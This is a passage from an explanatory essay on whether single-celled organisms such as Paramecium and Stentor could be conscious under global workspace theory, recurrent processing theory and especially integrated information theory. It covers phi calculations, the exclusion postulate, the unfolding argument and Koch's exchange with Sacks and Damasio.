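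Rouleau and Levin are right that "feedback" and "broadcasting" describe many things besides brains. But these broad terms leave out much of what the experiments found, such as feedback that depends on the whole scene and workspace activity that differs for each picture. Anyone applying these theories to a cell should look for those features, which nobody has yet found in a ciliate.

### Why learning doesn't contradict these theories

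None of these theories implies that all learning is conscious. Mallatt and colleagues regard Pavlovian conditioning as unconscious even in animals, and cite the isolated spinal cord as evidence. Feinberg and Mallatt chose complex learning as their criterion because they knew simple learning from reward and punishment could also be unconscious. They can therefore accept everything researchers have reported about *Stentor* and *Paramecium* without changing their view.

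Lamme accepts that much processing is unconscious. The feedforward sweep can reach the front of the brain and even help to stop an action without the person seeing the cue to stop. Perceptual learning, in which experience improves how an animal perceives something, might depend on recurrence, but habituation to a tap doesn't seem to be perceptual learning.

Global workspace theory makes no general claim about learning. Dehaene expects specialised unconscious processes to do a lot, and such a process could make a cell contract less after repeated taps. A harder case for him would be a ciliate that could hold information after the stimulus had gone and use it flexibly for several new purposes. He would then have to look for a workspace inside the cell, or accept that such abilities don't require one.

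## Integrated information theory applied to a single cell

Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) proposed the first version, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch later became one of its main defenders. IIT begins with features that every experience seems to have, whereas some other theories begin with the brain. One of these features is unity. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) gives the example of reading the word "HONEYMOON", which is a single experience and not an experience of "HONEY" plus a separate one of "MOON". Another feature is that each experience is specific, so it differs from a vast number of others.

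Tononi concluded that the physical basis of an experience must also be unified and specific. Its parts must constrain one another so much that the whole has causes and effects that the parts do not have separately. Phi measures how much is lost when the system is divided. If nothing is lost, phi is zero and the system as a whole is not conscious.

Integrated information theory does not require neurons. An element only needs two or more states, inputs that affect its state, and outputs that depend on it. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) gives neurons and logic gates as examples. A calcium channel in *Paramecium* would also qualify, since membrane voltage opens it and its opening changes the voltage. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* puts the human brain at the top of the scale and a single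 cell at the bottom.

The best evidence for the theory comes from humans. The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but they are organised in small modules that work largely independently, so its phi should be low. People who lose most of their cerebellum do not report being less conscious. Researchers have also stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses and recorded the electrical response. In conscious people the response is widespread and varied, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it stays local or becomes uniform.

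### A two-element example

In *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, Griffith (2014) applies an early version of phi to small networks. Suppose a network has two nodes, A and B, which are each on or off and update at the same moment. There are four possible previous states. If they are equally likely, finding out which one occurred provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information.

Suppose each element copies the other. If A is now on and B is off, then A must have been off and B on. The present state of the pair fixes its previous state, which is worth 2 bits. But A's present state reveals only what B was doing, and nothing about A's own past. The same goes for B. Phi is what the whole tells us beyond what the parts tell us about themselves:

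$$\varphi = I_{\text{whole}} - I_A - I_B = 2 - 0 - 0 = 2\ \text{bits}$$

If each element copies itself instead, the pair's current state still determines its previous state, but each element's current state now determines its own previous state. Phi is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 because the two elements are separate.

| Rule | Whole | A alone | B alone | Early phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
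| Each copies itself | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A copies B, and B always switches off | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

With more than two elements, there are many ways to divide the system, and phi depends on the division that loses least.

Griffith thought this measure scored copying too highly. Four elements in a ring, each copying its neighbour, scored 2 bits. A network in which every element combined signals from all four scored 1.65 bits, though it seems more integrated in the ordinary sense.

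### How the current version differs

In the last row of the table, B affects A but nothing affects B. The 2015 version of *Consciousness* requires every part of a system to affect the rest and be affected by it, so this pair would now have a phi of zero. So would any feedforward system, in which signals never loop back.

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, IIT 4.0. This version considers what a system's present state implies about its next state as well as its previous one. It also uses two separate quantities where phi once served both purposes. System integrated information determines which group of elements is conscious, and structure integrated information, written Φ, gives the amount of consciousness. The detailed pattern of causes and effects determines the content of the experience. For example, a grid of connected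 elements is supposed to produce an experience of space.

The result depends on what counts as an element, how long a time step lasts and which states an element can have. The theory requires trying every option and using the ones that give the highest values.

### Photodiodes, sand and *Paramecium*

Tononi and Koch accept that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a tiny amount of experience. It would experience only a difference between "this" and "not this", because experiencing light or dark would take more concepts. They compare it to matter one degree above absolute zero, which still contains some heat even though we would call it as cold as can be.

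Proponents of integrated information theory deny that everything is conscious. They hold that a grain of sand has no experience, and neither does a heap of sand or a feedforward network, however sophisticated the network's output.

They are more cautious about cells. In a note in their 2014 paper, they leave open whether it feels like something to be a single-celled organism. In The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Koch writes that the theory, taken to its logical conclusion, suggests some experience in all organisms, "including perhaps in Paramecium".

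### Exclusion

A *Paramecium* could have a phi above zero and still not be conscious. Under the exclusion rule, a system is conscious only if its phi is higher than that of every system that overlaps with it, whether larger or smaller. Two people in conversation affect each other, so the pair has some phi, but each brain has far more, so there are two minds and no third one made of both. In one of Tononi and Koch's diagrams, five small groups of elements each have a phi of 0.19 and the system they form has 0.03, so only the small groups are conscious.

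Under integrated information theory, a free-living cell is conscious as a whole only if it has a higher phi than any cluster of molecules inside it and any larger system that includes some of the water around it. If clusters inside a *Paramecium* have a higher phi, each has its own very faint experience and the cell as a whole has none. This at least gives a rule for counting minds in a cell with thousands of cilia, which a theory based on feedback alone lacks.

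Barrett and colleagues take exclusion further, arguing that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, though most of these systems are so slight that Tononi's group calls them "ontological dust". This is closer to panpsychism than what Tononi and Koch say about sand. On this view, a *Paramecium* certainly contains experience, but it could be one experience or a great many very slight ones.

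By contrast, under integrated information theory, a neuron in a working brain has no experience of its own if it belongs to a network with a higher phi than the neuron's. The same neuron might be conscious in a dish. This contradicts the cellular basis of consciousness, according to which the neuron and the person are both conscious.

Exclusion also limits how much phi the theory can attribute to single cells. A neuron, like a ciliate, contains a huge number of interacting molecules. If a neuron's phi were higher than that of the network around it, the neurons would be conscious and the person would not. Supporters have to assume that a neuron's phi is not higher, because nobody has done the calculation.

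The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that exclusion makes a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds it, although the theory says experience is intrinsic. For example, a neuron could lose its experience because its neighbours formed new connections with one another. Barrett and colleagues reply that "intrinsic" only has to mean independent of any outside observer's point of view. Their reply removes the contradiction, but it is still strange that a neuron could lose its experience this way.

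### Why nobody has computed phi for a ciliate

The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of elements grows. Ten elements can be divided in about 116,000 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion. Griffith estimated that a brute-force search becomes impossible, even for supercomputers, beyond 32 elements. *Paramecium* has far more cilia than that, and its channels and enzymes would add more elements.

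Phi has no definite value for real cells, so even a faster computer could not calculate it. The calculation requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. Suppose we describe *Stentor* as either extended or contracted. Two extended cells are then in the same state, but if one has just received thirty taps, it is less likely to contract at the next tap. The description leaves out the cell's memory, so the present state doesn't fix the probabilities. Adding the memory to the description doesn't solve the problem, because the theory requires comparing all descriptions, including the one without memory. Barrett and colleagues point out that the procedure gives no answer if even one description has this problem. They add that the formulas don't work for quantities that vary continuously without fixed limits, such as a membrane's voltage.

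The closest anyone has come is a model of part of a yeast cell. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017), Marshall, Kim and colleagues analysed nine proteins that control cell division in fission yeast, treating each as present or absent. One only sends signals, so it can't belong to an integrated system. Together, the other eight had a phi of 0.431 at the end of the division cycle. This figure comes from a later version of the measure, so it isn't comparable with the 2 bits above. Three of the eight also formed an integrated group, with a phi of 0.090, but exclusion would rule that group out because it overlaps with the larger one.

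The researchers were studying what makes a living thing autonomous and did not claim that yeast is conscious. They also tested a version of the network with fewer connections, which went through the same sequence of states but had a phi of zero.

Walker, Kim and Davies (2015), in *The Informational Architecture Of The Cell*, had applied an earlier version of phi to the same model and found that its average phi did not differ significantly from that of random networks of the same size. A phi above zero may therefore not distinguish a cell's chemistry from a random network.

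A causal model of *Paramecium* would need much more:

- a list of its channels, enzymes and other working parts, with the possible states of each
- the effect of every combination of states on the next one, including combinations that never occur naturally, which means intervening in the cell and not just watching it
- some of the surrounding water, so that the calculation could find the system's borders instead of assuming them

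Marshall and colleagues suggest that a cell's membrane could lie outside the integrated system and merely provide good conditions for it. That seems less likely in *Paramecium*, whose membrane channels both respond to the voltage across the membrane and change it.

### Why learning is not what matters

Phi depends on a system's present state and on how its parts affect one another now, not on whether the system learns. Two elements that copy each other will swap states forever without learning, yet under the early definition of phi they average as high a value as a pair normally can. A ciliate that could not habituate might likewise have a high phi because of its other chemistry.

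A system can also habituate with a phi of zero. In the leaky-integrator model of habituation, the memory weakens the response but the response does not affect the memory, so together they form a feedforward system, whose phi is zero. The memory by itself might count as something like Tononi and Koch's one-bit circuit. In negative feedback, which can also produce habituation, the response and its inhibitor affect each other, so their phi could be above zero. Observing that *Stentor* habituates to taps does not show which arrangement it has.

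Learning might still be indirect evidence of integrated information. Tononi and Koch cite simulated creatures that evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes, and the better-adapted ones had more integrated information. If evolution tends to solve hard problems with feedback, an organism that learns a lot probably has a fairly high phi. But habituation is easy to achieve without feedback, so this argument doesn't help much with *Stentor*.

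### A refutation or a discovery?

Some critics think a theory that finds consciousness in such simple things must be wrong. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the example of a flat grid of logic gates. Its phi grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, even when every gate is switched off and the grid is doing nothing. The theory therefore implies that a large enough grid would be more conscious than a person.

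Barrett and colleagues reply that a high phi should not be equated with a lot of consciousness. They say the inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, with no sense of time, and admit that even this is counterintuitive. Their reply also requires giving up Tononi and Koch's claim that phi measures how much consciousness there is.

The idea that ciliates are conscious is a much weaker objection to integrated information theory than the idea that grids are conscious, because many people find it at least conceivable that *Paramecium* feels something. The small network argument is also weak against this theory, because its supporters already accept that tiny networks can be conscious.

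Supporters can instead treat the theory's conclusion that single cells are conscious as a discovery. Barrett (2014), in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, argues that we can be certain only of our own consciousness, so we should judge a theory by how well it describes human consciousness. Tononi and Koch compare their extrapolations to black holes, which physicists derived from general relativity before anyone observed one.

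This is a reasonable way to do science, but the human evidence is not yet strong enough to support conclusions about a ciliate. The magnetic-pulse experiments measured how varied the brain's response was, not phi, and their results also fit global workspace theory. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak version of IIT, which says that integration and information go along with consciousness in brains, from the strong version, which says that consciousness is integrated information. The experiments support the weak version, which implies nothing about *Paramecium*. Moreover, astronomers could look for black holes, but nobody knows what observation would reveal experience in a cell.

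Reber and colleagues agree that cells are conscious but object that integrated information theory would make some non-living things conscious too. If someone shakes a beaker of sand, the grains sort themselves by size and so interact, but nobody would conclude that the beaker is conscious. They say the same of a camera built into a self-driving car.

Exclusion answers much of this objection. The pile would be conscious only if it were more integrated than anything inside it, which seems very unlikely because shaken grains affect one another only weakly. Tononi and Koch also expect a digital computer to break up into many tiny systems, and the same would probably happen to the car's electronics. But Reber and colleagues are right that the theory allows some non-living systems to be conscious, and Aaronson's grid is a better example than theirs.

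Their own solution is to accept the theory's requirements as necessary and add those of the cellular basis of consciousness, such as a membrane. This rules out the grid but doesn't explain why only living things would have experiences.

### The unfolding argument

A feedforward network can give the same outputs for the same inputs as a network with feedback, at least over a limited time. For example, if two elements copy each other for three steps, eight elements in four rows of two can reach the same final state, with each row passing its states to the next with left and right swapped. The pair has a phi above zero, but the four rows have a phi of zero because no signal returns to an earlier row.

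Tononi and Koch point out that a feedforward system would need far more elements than a brain to reproduce all of a person's behaviour, but on their theory it would have no experience.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Michael Herzog and two colleagues turned this into an objection called the unfolding argument:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do.
2. A system with feedback and its unfolded version would report and do the same things.
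3. IIT implies that the first could be conscious while the second could not.
4. Therefore, no experiment of this kind could show that IIT is right about the difference.

"The unfolding argument: Why IIT and other causal structure theories cannot explain consciousness" concludes that such theories are either false or beyond the reach of science. It considers a zombie, a system that gives the same reports as a conscious one but that the theory counts as unconscious. If we trust the zombie's reports, the theory is false, and if we don't, it is unclear why we should trust the reports that support the theory.

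Tononi and Koch answer that we have to look at the circuitry as well as the behaviour. They think behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in humans and other evolved organisms, so we can test the theory on ourselves and then apply it to stranger systems. The people in the experiments all have brains of the same kind, so these tests don't require anyone to trust a zombie's reports.

That reply is enough to defend ordinary experiments on people, but those experiments can't separate the claim that feedback matters in itself from the claim that it matters because of what it lets a brain do. A proposed test tries to address this by comparing silent neurons with neurons that researchers have disabled. According to the theory, silent neurons still contribute to experience and disabled ones don't. But if the neurons send no signals in either case, it is hard to see how the person could report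 a difference.

The problem is worse for ciliates, which give no reports at all. A *Stentor* that habituates through negative feedback and one that habituates without it could ignore the same taps. IIT could treat the two cells differently, but no test of their behaviour would show whether IIT was right.

### Koch and the cell membrane

In an open letter in *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*, the neurologists Sacks and Damasio and three co-authors urged Koch to look for the roots of consciousness in single cells. They proposed that sentience begins when positive ions rush through a cell's membrane. They thought sentience required more than a membrane and a metabolism, which all cells have. Some cells are special because they react within milliseconds, and single-celled organisms do this with the same kind of channels that neurons use. In animals, billions of such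 cells would have to coordinate to produce a mind.

According to the letter, an action potential barely changes the ion content of the squid's giant nerve fibre but changes it by about 10% in the fine branches of most neurons. The authors suspected that only the larger changes matter for experience.

Koch agreed that people could not be conscious without this flow of ions, but said the same is true of a beating heart. During a major epileptic seizure, ions pour into neurons all over the cortex, yet the patient loses consciousness. The neurons of the cerebellum fire at a high rate but seem to contribute almost nothing to consciousness. He also imagined a universe made of antimatter, where the ions would have the opposite charge but cells would work just as they do here, so the charge can't be what matters. He concluded that the flow's overall causal effect on the system is what matters.

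Koch's examples show that an inflow of ions is not enough to make a person conscious, but they leave open whether it is enough to make a cell conscious. Each neuron might feel something during a seizure while the patient feels nothing, and his correspondents had already said in their letter that an animal's mind requires coordination. To rule out sentient neurons, Koch would need the theory's exclusion postulate, which his correspondents had no reason to accept.

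The two views could even lead to the same conclusion about *Paramecium*. Its calcium spike is the kind of inflow sought in the letter, and the feedback that drives the spike is the kind of effect that IIT requires a system to have on itself. Koch did not claim this. He shared the hunch in the letter that it may feel like something to be a worm, but said that no experiment could currently settle whether worms or single-celled organisms are sentient.
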